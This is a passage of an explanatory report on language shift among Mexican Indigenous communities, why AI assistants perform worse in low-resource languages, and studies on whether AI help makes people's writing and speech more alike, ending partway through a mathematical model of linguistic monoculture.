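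If the errors are independent, *r* is 0, and a hundred communities reduce the variance to 1% of *v*. If *r* is 0.5, they reduce it only to about 50%, roughly the same as two independent communities would. Adding people who err in the same way hardly helps. The argument works best for questions with a right answer, and it requires communities to compare their answers, which they can't do without a common language.

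Many people also feel that a language or a way of life is worth keeping for its own sake, even if linguists had recorded every word and nobody could learn anything more from it. Davis objects that Chaucer's English has gone as completely as many small languages, yet hardly anyone mourns it. One possible reply is that as Chaucer's English changed, grandparents and grandchildren could always talk to each other, and no generation had to be ashamed of how its parents spoke. On that view, much of what people mourn is the break between generations, which Juana and Lucía would feel.

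The case for convergence starts with its practical benefits. A shared language lets people move for work, follow a doctor's advice and argue with officials. In The New Republic's *Dying Languages Should Be Saved*, John McWhorter calls the fall in the number of languages a symptom of unity, though he also writes of the horrors of aggression and dislocation behind it. The practical benefits are a stronger reason to learn Spanish than to give up Mixtec.

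Some differences between cultures are also harmful. Davis quotes the writer Krishnan, who points out that the polite forms of some languages perpetuate caste distinctions. In 2007 the authorities of Santa María Quiegolani, a Zapotec town in Oaxaca, threw out the votes for Eufrosina Cruz, a mayoral candidate, because she was a woman. She campaigned against the rule, and since 2015 the federal constitution has prohibited customary rules that stop women from voting or holding office. Convergence on a national norm gave women in the town a right they had lacked, without requiring anyone to stop speaking Zapotec.

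### Were national values converging before AI?

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that values had become less alike across countries. Many social scientists had expected them to become more alike in the late twentieth century, when languages were disappearing fast and television and trade reached almost everywhere.

They used the World Values Survey, which has run seven waves of questions about people's beliefs in many countries since 1981. Their data cover 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. For each of the 40 values questions asked in every wave, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40.

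Differences between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. Between the first wave of the survey and the last, the spread increased by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of people in Australia and 32% in Pakistan named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% and 49% did. More often, though, views changed in one group of countries and hardly changed in another, rather than moving in opposite directions. On the seven questions that diverged most, average views in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

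Some of this could have come from different countries joining the survey over the years. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that these countries' values were further apart in both later decades than in the first. The average change was small, at about 0.004 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1. Countries near each other have become more alike, even as the world has grown more varied overall.

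The world lost languages for forty years while national values moved apart, which counts against any simple rule that diversity of values follows diversity of languages. But language loss mostly happens within countries, and this comparison treats each country as a single unit. If every Mixtec village adopted the views of Mexico City, Mexico's average would barely change, and the survey could still show Mexico's values moving away from Pakistan's.

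The data are a useful baseline because they end in 2022, before AI assistants could have had much effect on anyone's values. On the questions where answers diverged most, the spread grew mainly in the first five waves and levelled off over the last three. So if later waves show no further divergence, AI will not necessarily be the reason.

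## How do AI assistants affect the choice of which language to use?

Assistants work much better in Spanish or English than in Mexico's Indigenous languages, so they give bilingual people a practical reason to use the dominant language. Researchers know a fair amount about this gap in quality but very little about whether it leads bilingual people to switch languages. They know nothing yet about whether any such switching affects which language parents speak to their children.

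### Why assistants work worse in small languages

A language model learns from text, and most small languages have very little of it. Translation systems learn best from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest entry whose team had 16,145 such pairs for Spanish and the Nahuatl of Orizaba, in Veracruz, and 8,966 for Wixárika, a language of western Mexico. For Yucatec Maya, which has hundreds of thousands of speakers, the team had only the 50 examples the organisers supplied.

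Much of the text that does exist would not help an assistant much with practical questions, such as one about a sick goat. AmericasNLP, a research workshop on Indigenous languages of the Americas, runs a regular translation contest. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest's training data for Nahuatl include documents from the colonial era, while the 2025 test used the modern Nahuatl of the Huasteca region. For Wayuunaiki, a language of Colombia and Venezuela, the sources include the Bible, grammar books and the Colombian constitution.

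Recorded speech is even scarcer, which is a serious problem because many speakers of Indigenous languages have never learned to write them. Quechua has about 7.2 million speakers, but *Giving Voice to the Constitution* (2026) reports that the organisers of a yearly speech-translation contest could offer entrants only about an hour and 40 minutes of Quechua speech with Spanish translations, plus some 48 to 60 hours with transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio, most of it in English.

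Many of these languages also build long words out of many parts. In Nahuatl, *nimitztlazohtla* means "I love you": *ni* is "I", *mitz* is "you" and *tlazohtla* is "love". A single verb can have a huge number of forms, and if a model is trained on little Nahuatl, most of them will be missing from its training data. INAH's *En conferencia, debaten los retos de las lenguas indígenas* (2026) describes a September 2026 lecture in which Manuel Mager, one of the organisers of AmericasNLP, named this word structure and the lack of digitised text as obstacles.

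The way models process text makes this worse. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them. Companies build their list of tokens from strings of letters that are common in their training text, so frequent Spanish words stay whole while Nahuatl words break into many small pieces, often at points unrelated to their meaning. More tokens take more computing, and developers who build on these models usually pay by the token. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies have since enlarged their token lists, so the gap has probably narrowed for many languages.

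Companies improve their assistants by paying people to rate the answers, and they would struggle to find enough raters for small languages. The Otomí in the 2025 contest, for example, comes from Ixtenco, in Tlaxcala, where fewer than 460 people speak it. Many Indigenous languages also have no standard spelling, so a rater from one town may reject an answer that a speaker from the next town would accept.

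The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain how well models understand it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) compared three popular models with human readers in 12 languages. The models did worse than people in all 12, but did better in several Romance languages than in English, even though some of those Romance languages have much less text. Models may do better in languages close to Spanish or English because they can use what they have learned about those two. This would help them a good deal with Galician but hardly at all with Mixtec.

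### Test results by language

The AmericasNLP contests mostly use a score called chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a system's output shares with a human's version. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 100 for identical text. Good systems for widely spoken European languages often score above 60.

| Language | Spanish into the language, 2025 | The language into Spanish, 2025 | Image captions, 2026 |
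|---|---|---|---|
| Chatino | 36.5 | 35.8 | not tested |
| Guaraní | 35.7 | 35.9 | 23.1 |
| Quechua | 32.7 | 37.2 | not tested |
| Wixárika | 28.3 | 26.3 | 17.6 |
| Nahuatl | 22.4 | 26.4 | 25.4 |
| Rarámuri | 16.0 | 19.7 | not tested |
| Otomí | 12.8 | 20.8 | not tested |
| Yucatec Maya | not tested | not tested | 21.1 |

The 2025 columns give the best score by any system, and the last column gives the scores of Dhawan's team, which won the 2026 contest overall. The two years used different tasks and, for Nahuatl, different variants, so the figures do not show progress or decline. Chatino's fairly high score may be due to its test sentences, which came from Mexican court records and probably repeat many stock phrases.

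De Gibert and colleagues think translation into Indigenous languages has reached a plateau because there isn't enough data. In the 2025 competition, the organisers used a 2023 method as the baseline, and entrants beat it for only one language in each direction of translation. But the official ranking excluded closed commercial models, and the only one any team used to translate was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. So the plateau is weak evidence of how well the best assistants translate these languages.

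In 2026 eight teams wrote captions in five languages for photographs of Indigenous cultures, and human judges rated the best entries. Bui, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning*, call the task largely unsolved. The best captions were understandable but had too little detail and showed too little knowledge of the culture. For Maya, the judges preferred the entry from GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to those from systems that researchers had adapted to the task. Lara and Raval (2026), in *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning*, had given GPT-5.5 no extra training and no examples. Newer models have come out since, so the best assistants are probably better in Maya today than these results suggest, but measuring how much better would take another test.

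The scores can change even when the text looks the same to a reader. A computer can store an accented letter in two ways that look identical on a screen. Dhawan (2026), in *Team Gators Wins the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task*, reports that when the team switched its captions in Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, to the form the organisers used, the score in its trials rose from 11.50 to 17.02.

Most small languages have no published test of how well AI models handle them. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on 43 languages of Ghana, most of which had no public benchmark before. It used sentences from the Bible, which are available in many languages but are a poor guide to how a model would handle a question about school fees. Some of the models may also have been trained on those verses.

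### What has changed since 2013

In *Digital language death* (2013), the mathematical linguist András Kornai predicted that fewer than 5% of the world's languages would become digitally alive. He counted a language as digitally alive only if people used it with each other online, so recordings in an archive were not enough. In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much data researchers had for them. The top class held seven languages, including English and Spanish, while 2,191 languages fell into the bottom class, with almost no data.

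When these papers appeared, engineers usually needed a lot of text in a language to build anything useful for it. Models that learn many languages together need less text in each, because some of what they learn from one language carries over to others. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), which presents a translation system for an Amazonian language, cites earlier work on a system for 200 languages and a 2026 system for 1,600. Kornai's 5% would be about 350 languages.

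His distinction has held up better than his number. A translation system may cover a language that nobody uses online, and may cover it badly. Chang warns that a model can nominally write a small language while spelling it inconsistently and filling gaps with words from the dominant one. Joshi's classes measured how much data each language had, so they can't show whether Tomás would get a usable answer in Mixtec either.

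### The argument that assistants speed up the shift

Juana needed Spanish only at the market, while Mateo also needed it at school and work. On this argument, the assistant is one more domain where people can use Spanish but not Mixtec. This raises the status of Spanish, and parents count the assistant among the things their child will need Spanish for.

How much harm this does depends on what the assistant replaces. Suppose Tomás, Lucía's cousin, would once have asked an uncle in Mixtec about a sick goat. If he now asks his phone in Spanish, the village has lost a conversation in Mixtec, and over the years it could lose many. If he would otherwise have rung a vet in town or searched the web, he would have used Spanish anyway, so his use of Mixtec hasn't changed. Practical advice is the most common type of request to ChatGPT. Some of it must replace advice from relatives and neighbours, but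 nobody has measured how much.

People may switch to Spanish even when the assistant works to some extent in Mixtec. Chang points out that people also switch to avoid repeated corrections and explanations, and that even a small difference in quality can matter when a mistake would have serious consequences. A mother asking about a dose of medicine has good reason to use the language in which the assistant is most reliable.

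Taiwan offers a partial precedent. Hakka is a Chinese language spoken by a minority there, and most of its speakers also know Mandarin. National surveys in 2004, 2011 and 2016 linked the break in passing Hakka from parents to children with television, moves away from Hakka districts and marriage outside the group. Television brought Mandarin into homes where people had spoken Hakka, much as a phone could bring Spanish into a Mixtec home. These are associations, though, and the families who watched the most television may have differed in other ways. Chang presents convenience as a possible cause of further loss, not an observed one.

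The more serious doubt is that the effect may be small. An assistant adds fairly little to the benefits parents already expect from Spanish, and a couple who already speak only Spanish to their children cannot shift any further toward it. The effect could be larger in places such as the Nahuatl-speaking highlands of Veracruz, where people still speak Nahuatl for most of the day and could switch much more of their speech to Spanish.

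### The argument that they slow it down

Good translation and speech tools could have the opposite effect. Juana could describe her symptoms in Mixtec while the doctor read them in Spanish, and then hear the reply in Mixtec. The state certifies so few interpreters that for many languages a phone may be the only interpreter available. If the tools worked well, parents would have one less reason to fear that a child who speaks Mixtec will struggle outside the village. The tools would only have to keep Mixtec useful enough to be worth teaching to children alongside Spanish.

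In 2025 the best test scores for translation into Spanish were higher than those for translation out of it for 11 of the 13 languages. Scores in different languages are only roughly comparable, but large models are far better at Spanish than at any Indigenous language. This suggests that the doctor would tend to understand Juana better than she would understand the doctor's instructions, including the dose.

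Translation also does nothing to reduce the shame some people feel about speaking their language. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) argues that languages become endangered because of privilege and conceit, and because their speakers have no say in political institutions, none of which AI will change. Its example is extreme, since small communities in China have very little room to organise. But the argument also applies to parents in Yucatán who stopped speaking Maya to their children because other people looked down on it, though less to a family that switched because Spanish was easier.

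The two arguments are compatible, because a bad tool can push people towards Spanish and a good one can let them stay in Mixtec. The order in which the tools arrive could therefore matter. If assistants worked well only in Spanish for ten or twenty years, that would cover much of the time when today's young speakers are raising children. At Mexico's current loss rates, fewer families would be able to use an excellent Mixtec assistant that arrived afterwards.

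### Which language people use with assistants

There is almost no data on how AI assistants affect which language bilingual people use. The closest large study, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), analysed 686,722 conversations between 54,841 people and Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller.

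They also compared how much people used each language with how well 15 models scored in it on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The average score was 64.6 for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for the five African languages. People used languages that scored below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages hardly appeared in the usage data. Among languages that scored above 65, use rose with the score.

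This is consistent with poor quality driving people to English, but there are other explanations. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of the countries, especially poor ones. Many African schools teach in English, so pupils who typed their homework into Copilot may have used English because the homework was in English. Sampling may also explain some of the pattern, because the study took at most 250 users from each country. A language confined to one country could therefore account for fewer than 1 in 200 users in the sample, however popular it was. That limit can't explain the result for Arabic, which is the main language of about twenty countries but was still less than a hundredth as common as English.

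Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and they had no record of which languages each person knew. A user in Nairobi who writes in English may have tried Swahili and given up, or may never have wanted to use it. They suggest that a better test would be to watch what happens when a company releases a model that is suddenly much better in a local language. If the same people then switched from English back to that language, poor quality would be the likely reason they had stopped using it.

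People can also respond to a bad assistant by not using it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, compared 147 countries and economies and found that the share of people who used AI was about 20% lower where the main languages have little digital text, after allowing for income, electricity, internet access and age. People who don't use an assistant miss any benefits it offers, but it doesn't draw them into another language. If many speakers of small languages respond this way, assistants will cause less language shift and more inequality than the argument about a new domain implies.

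### Who is exposed in Mexico

Mexico's yearly internet survey first asked about Indigenous languages in 2025. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional sobre Disponibilidad y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información* (2026) found that 4.7% of the country's 104.9 million internet users, about 4.9 million people, speak one. INEGI counted 7.4 million speakers in 2023, so roughly two thirds of them are online, or closer to 70% if children too young for the internet survey are excluded. These shares are approximate because they combine two surveys from different years. Among all Mexicans aged six and over, 86.1% are online.

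The gap in internet use is closing fast. In rural Mexico, the share of people online rose by 6.7 percentage points in a single year, to 75.2%. Even Chiapas, the state with the lowest share, has reached 71.2%. Age makes a bigger difference than place. According to INEGI, 97.6% of Mexicans aged 15 to 24 use the internet, compared with 30.3% of those aged 75 and over. The people most likely to use an assistant are therefore those who will soon choose which language to speak to their children, while many of the most fluent speakers are offline.

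These figures show who could use an assistant, but not who does or in which language. A 2024 survey by the telecommunications regulator, IFT, also has no results on AI assistants or on which language people use online. *Patrones de consumo, niveles de satisfacción y experiencia de uso* covers 3,504 adults who identify as Indigenous, live in places with many Indigenous households and already use a phone or the internet. Of those who use the internet, 88.1% send messages over it, 79.9% make voice or video calls, and 85.9% think the internet is important for preserving and promoting their culture.

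The popularity of calls is a good sign for these languages. A migrant in Mexico City who calls home can speak Mixtec without knowing how to spell it, and without software that understands it. So going online can give a small language a new domain as well as take old ones away. An assistant, however, has no Mixtec speaker at the other end, so the migrant can use Mixtec with it only if the software understands the language.

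### Machine-translated text and the models that learn from it

Many small Wikipedia editions have filled up with automatic translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers who edit four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles in them were uncorrected machine translations.

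Translation errors can compound in small languages. Someone who doesn't speak the language runs an English article through a translator and posts the result on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is one of the few large sources of free text in many small languages, so companies train their next models on it. Those models learn the translator's mistakes as normal usage, and people use them to write more articles. A few thousand bad pages would have little effect among the billions of good ones in a large language, but they may be half of all the text available in a small one.

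Chang cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on machine-made text came to use a narrower range of words, sentence structures and meanings. The experiments don't show that people's speech changes. A child who learns Greenlandic from her parents and doesn't read a poorly translated encyclopedia won't pick up its errors. Adult learners are at more risk because they may have no speaker nearby to tell them that a sentence is nonsense.

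Machine-made text can also help, if researchers choose and check it. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) concludes that well-curated synthetic sentences can substantially improve translation for Indigenous languages. For Guaraní, Dhawan's team added about 27,000 machine-translated pairs to its existing 26,000, and its score in trials rose from about 21 to about 50. Most of that gain did not carry over to the official test, where the team scored 23.1, so the benefit of synthetic text looks less certain than the trials alone suggest. Dhawan and colleagues warn that their trials could give inflated scores, because the examples they showed the model came from the same small set as the trial items. The added sentences may also have happened to suit the trial images.

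### What the Hakka framework says it depends on

Chang describes how AI could either help or harm Hakka. In the harmful case, poor Hakka tools lead people to use Mandarin, and machine-generated text replaces the Hakka they no longer write. Chang does not expect every language to follow the same sequence.

For an AI assistant to help keep a smaller language in use, its data have to cover different dialects, age groups and everyday kinds of speech, not just include more text, and the model has to keep those differences in its answers. The assistant also has to be useful for things people want to do, preferably by voice, and speakers need real power to correct it and to decide how others use their recordings. Giving the model access to a search engine is not enough to meet these requirements. In one set of experiments that Chang cites, search improved models' scores on cultural facts but did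 not make their answers seem more familiar with the culture, and it sometimes made them more stereotyped.

Chang would judge success by whether people keep completing real tasks in Hakka after the novelty has worn off. The amount of Hakka text online would be a poor measure, since a machine can produce any amount. Studies would also have to separate fluent speakers from people who grew up hearing Hakka but speak little of it, because the same assistant might help the first group keep using the language and help the second start using it more. Chang doubts that an assistant can replace parents who speak the language to their children.

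## Do AI assistants make people write and speak more alike?

Texts that people write with AI help are often more alike than texts they write alone, and in one experiment the help made Indian participants write more like Americans. There is much less evidence that the similarity persists when people write or speak without help. That evidence is mostly about single words, some of which have already gone out of fashion.

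That second kind of evidence matters more for a comparison with language shift. Lucía can't answer her grandmother in Mixtec even when no Spanish speaker is in the room, but someone who stops using an assistant may go back to writing as they did before.

### An experiment in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Whenever these participants paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared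 in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

The researchers compared the texts with software that turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They scored how close two lists were, with 1 meaning a match. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country.

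That figure doesn't show whose style changed, so the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. With AI, Indians came closer to the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans came closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small. Some of the difference between them may arise because the Indians relied more on the suggestions. About 53% of their text came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans.

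A simple program guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with it. For the emails alone, which had no reason to mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55%. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

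One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, while texts written with AI tended to focus on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians named sushi as a favourite when writing with AI, and none did without it. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, but Indians were hardly more likely to choose Christmas with AI (5 of 36) than without it (3 of 24).

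The study is too small to settle how large the effect is. Its test of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts from only 118 people as separate observations. But the effect could be larger elsewhere, since Indians who work on an English-language website probably know American culture better than most Indians do.

### When AI help makes texts more alike

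People probably keep less of their own style when they hand over more of the writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. About half of those 55 had it write little or none of the essay. Among those who relied on it heavily, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on the question, and the writers more often said the result was less creative and not in their own voice. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and some may have relied on it because they had no strong opinion already.

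A second part of the study avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments, and had models from three companies revise them. The students had already revised the same essays, and their changes were small and varied. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction regardless of company, and the results were unlike anything the students had written. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models could change the meaning. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition the student had not mentioned.

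*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of a person's idiolect, their individual way of using language, is lost when an AI assistant rewrites their messages. Researchers train software to recognise authors from their own messages, then test it on the rewritten versions. If it identifies the right author for 80% of the originals and 50% of the rewritten versions, the "idiolect erasure rate" is 30 percentage points. The rate depends on the software, the writers and the instructions as well as on the assistant, so no assistant has a single score.

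AI help doesn't always make texts more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the groups were allowed to use AI. The share of text that a detector flagged as machine-written was 22 percentage points higher in those groups, but their essays were no more similar to each other than essays from the groups without AI. The average similarity score was 0.788 without AI, and the difference between the two conditions was 0.003.

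Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions leave more room for variety than tasks with a few obvious answers. But the questions about food and festivals were open-ended too. The way the students used ChatGPT seems a more likely explanation. Over half asked it to explain something and only 29% asked it to draft an answer, while the Indian and American writers got suggestions mid-sentence.

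The instructions given to an AI also affect how much essays vary. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays on six features of their structure. AI made some features more uniform but made others, such as the number of perspectives an essay considered, more varied. With more specific instructions, the same model made the essays' depth of argument more varied instead of less. According to the paper, its automatic scoring needs to be checked against human experts, and the effects need to be tested with students and AI going back and forth as they would in practice.

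The evidence of convergence is more consistent for ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers of short stories received ideas from a language model. The ideas helped the writers individually, but their stories as a group were less diverse. A later analysis by De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled many studies and found a small reduction in the diversity of ideas in real-world settings too, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

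Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review why language models' writing lacks variety. A model learns to predict what comes next in its training text, so it favours common ways of continuing a sentence, usually those of dominant cultures, over rare ones. Further training on people's ratings of its answers makes it more helpful but reduces the variety of its style. Adding randomness to its word choice isn't enough to restore that variety.

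### AI-typical words in scientific papers

Since 2023, scientists have used some words far more often than before. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses this increase to estimate how many papers had AI help. It takes 379 words that had become unusually common and projects from the 2018–2022 trend how often each would have appeared without AI. By that projection, the word *these* would have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%.

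If β is the share of abstracts with AI help, h the share of unassisted abstracts that contain the word, and m the share of assisted ones that do, then the share q that the researchers observe is

q = (1 − β)h + βm

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1. Putting in 1 gives the lowest possible value of β:

β ≥ (q − h)/(1 − h) = (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

So at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help. Looking for any of a large set of words raises the estimate, because an assisted paper is almost certain to contain at least one of them. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. The 89% is the share of papers in which AI affected some passage, not the share of text that AI wrote. In samples of equal length, Discussion sections showed signs of AI help about twice as often as Methods sections.

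The estimates for 2025 range from 28% of papers in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea. Before 2023, researchers in countries with few native English speakers used the AI-typical words much less than researchers in English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often.

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, compared whole abstracts instead of single words. They measured how similar 5.65 million papers with authors in non-English-speaking countries were to American papers in the same field and year. After ChatGPT came out, papers containing words typical of AI moved closer to the American ones than other papers did. The effect was strongest for teams from countries whose languages are least like English. The measure can't fully separate style from topic, and the researchers will have missed AI help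 that left no such words.

This convergence has benefits. A researcher in Seoul may no longer have to pay an editor to make her paper sound American, and a reviewer has one less reason to mark it down. Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether the result is genuine inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard. But traces of authors' native languages are fading from their English abstracts. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found these traces weaker in recent texts, and weaker still after a model rewrote the abstracts. The paper treats the effect of this full rewrite as an upper limit, since most authors don't hand over a whole abstract.

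The new style is also spreading to other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that AI-typical vocabulary appeared in Korean abstracts about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. An adapted version of Holzwarth and colleagues' method puts the share of Korean abstracts written with AI help at 42% in 2025 and 72% in 2026. A preliminary comparison found the same family of words in Vietnamese a year later.

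Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They tracked 14,484 common words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 of the words became more common, and 199, including *good* and *happen*, became less common. Another 71 rose in frequency and then fell. The variety of words within a paper showed no break in any of the five fields they studied.

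This is compatible with the estimate of 89%, because an assistant can edit nearly every paper and leave most of the words unchanged. But the variety of words within a paper is a poor test of homogenisation, because papers could each have a varied vocabulary and still be identical to one another. Bekkerman and colleagues also compared papers with each other, which is a better test. They found no change in physics or mathematics, and a steady convergence in computer science that began long before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences, papers became more alike after 2022, largely because journals added standard passages on matters such as licences and authors' roles. However, two papers chosen at random share so few words that this comparison mostly reflects their topics and could easily miss a common style.

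### AI-typical words in speech

An author can accept a sentence with *delve* in it from an AI assistant and never use the word herself, so unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of what people have picked up.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, up to April 2026. They used software to remove scripted episodes. To estimate how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT, they used a mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and whose combined use had matched that word's use in earlier years. In science and technology podcasts, the use of *delve* rose to 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts and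 fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

Use of *delve* then fell, and by the last months of the data it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. Scientific writers also used it less. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found it in 0.3% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2024 and 0.1% in 2025, while *underscore* kept rising. Yakura and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline, that speakers had learned that *delve* marked a text as AI-written and that OpenAI's newer models used it less. If speakers avoided the word on purpose, they can resist an assistant's influence once they notice it, but if they only heard it less, they were still following the models. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase*, which attracted less attention,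 have stayed more common in speech.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also found a rise in a smaller study, but they are more cautious about the cause. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* compares word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Of 20 AI-typical words, 14 became more common, though only five clearly did. Synonyms of such words showed no overall change. One of the five was *align*, which may have become more common because people on technology podcasts were talking more about aligning AI.

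Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives the best evidence of causation. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as *mug* instead of *cup*. After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

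The effect was about as large as in conversations between humans, but a popular assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people, while a friend who says *mug* influences only a few. The participants already knew both words, though, and the experiment ended within minutes of the game, so it doesn't show whether they were still saying *mug* the following week.

### Writing after the assistant has gone

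Two experiments tested people after a longer delay, with conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes brought their students back about a week later to write another essay on the same topic without AI. The detector found no more machine-like text in the essays of students who had used AI the first time than in the other group's, and their essays were no more similar to each other. The students who had used AI wrote somewhat better essays on average, though those who had mostly let it write for them had lost their earlier advantage.

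Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students in China who did creative tasks over five days, some of them with ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT had better ideas while they had it, but their ideas grew more alike. When they worked without it on day 7 and day 30, their ideas were no longer better but were still more alike.

The American study was larger, but its students used AI in only one session, and most of them asked it for explanations. Liu and colleagues' students used it day after day to produce ideas. Repeated use may leave habits that a single session does not, or the Chinese result may be a fluke of a small sample. Deciding between these explanations would take a larger version of the Chinese experiment, run over months.

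Sourati and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that writing styles on Reddit, the discussion site, have also become less varied. Nobody can tell which posts had AI help, so this may only show that more people use AI to write them, rather than a lasting change in how people write. The distinction may not matter much to readers, because if people write nearly everything with an assistant, the texts they read will be alike whether or not the writers could still write differently on their own.

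All the participants in these experiments had learned to write before they used an assistant, or at least could have, so they had habits to go back to. A child who writes with an assistant from the start may have no such habits, and that would be closer to Lucía's position than to Mateo's. None of these studies followed such children.

### A model of linguistic monoculture

Sourati and colleagues argue that the process reinforces itself, because people absorb the model's style and later models learn from what those people write, which reduces variety further. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) modeled this idea mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, and their results only partly support it.

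They describe a style by how often a writer uses each of many features, such as a word or a type of sentence. To take one feature, suppose that Tomás, Lucía's cousin, prefers to open 80% of his Spanish messages by asking after the other person's family, while a colleague in Mexico City prefers to do so in 20% of hers. Both use an assistant that does it in 30% of the messages it drafts.

Let r be a writer's preferred rate, q the assistant's rate, and λ the pull to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The pull might come from readers or employers who like the assistant's style. At each step a writer moves part of the way towards a mixture of the two rates:

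new rate = (1 − α) × old rate + α × [(1 − λ)r + λq]

The number α sets the speed. If it is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, Tomás goes from 80% to 75%, then to 71%, and so on in ever smaller steps. He stops when his rate equals the part in square brackets:

final rate = (1 − λ)r + λq

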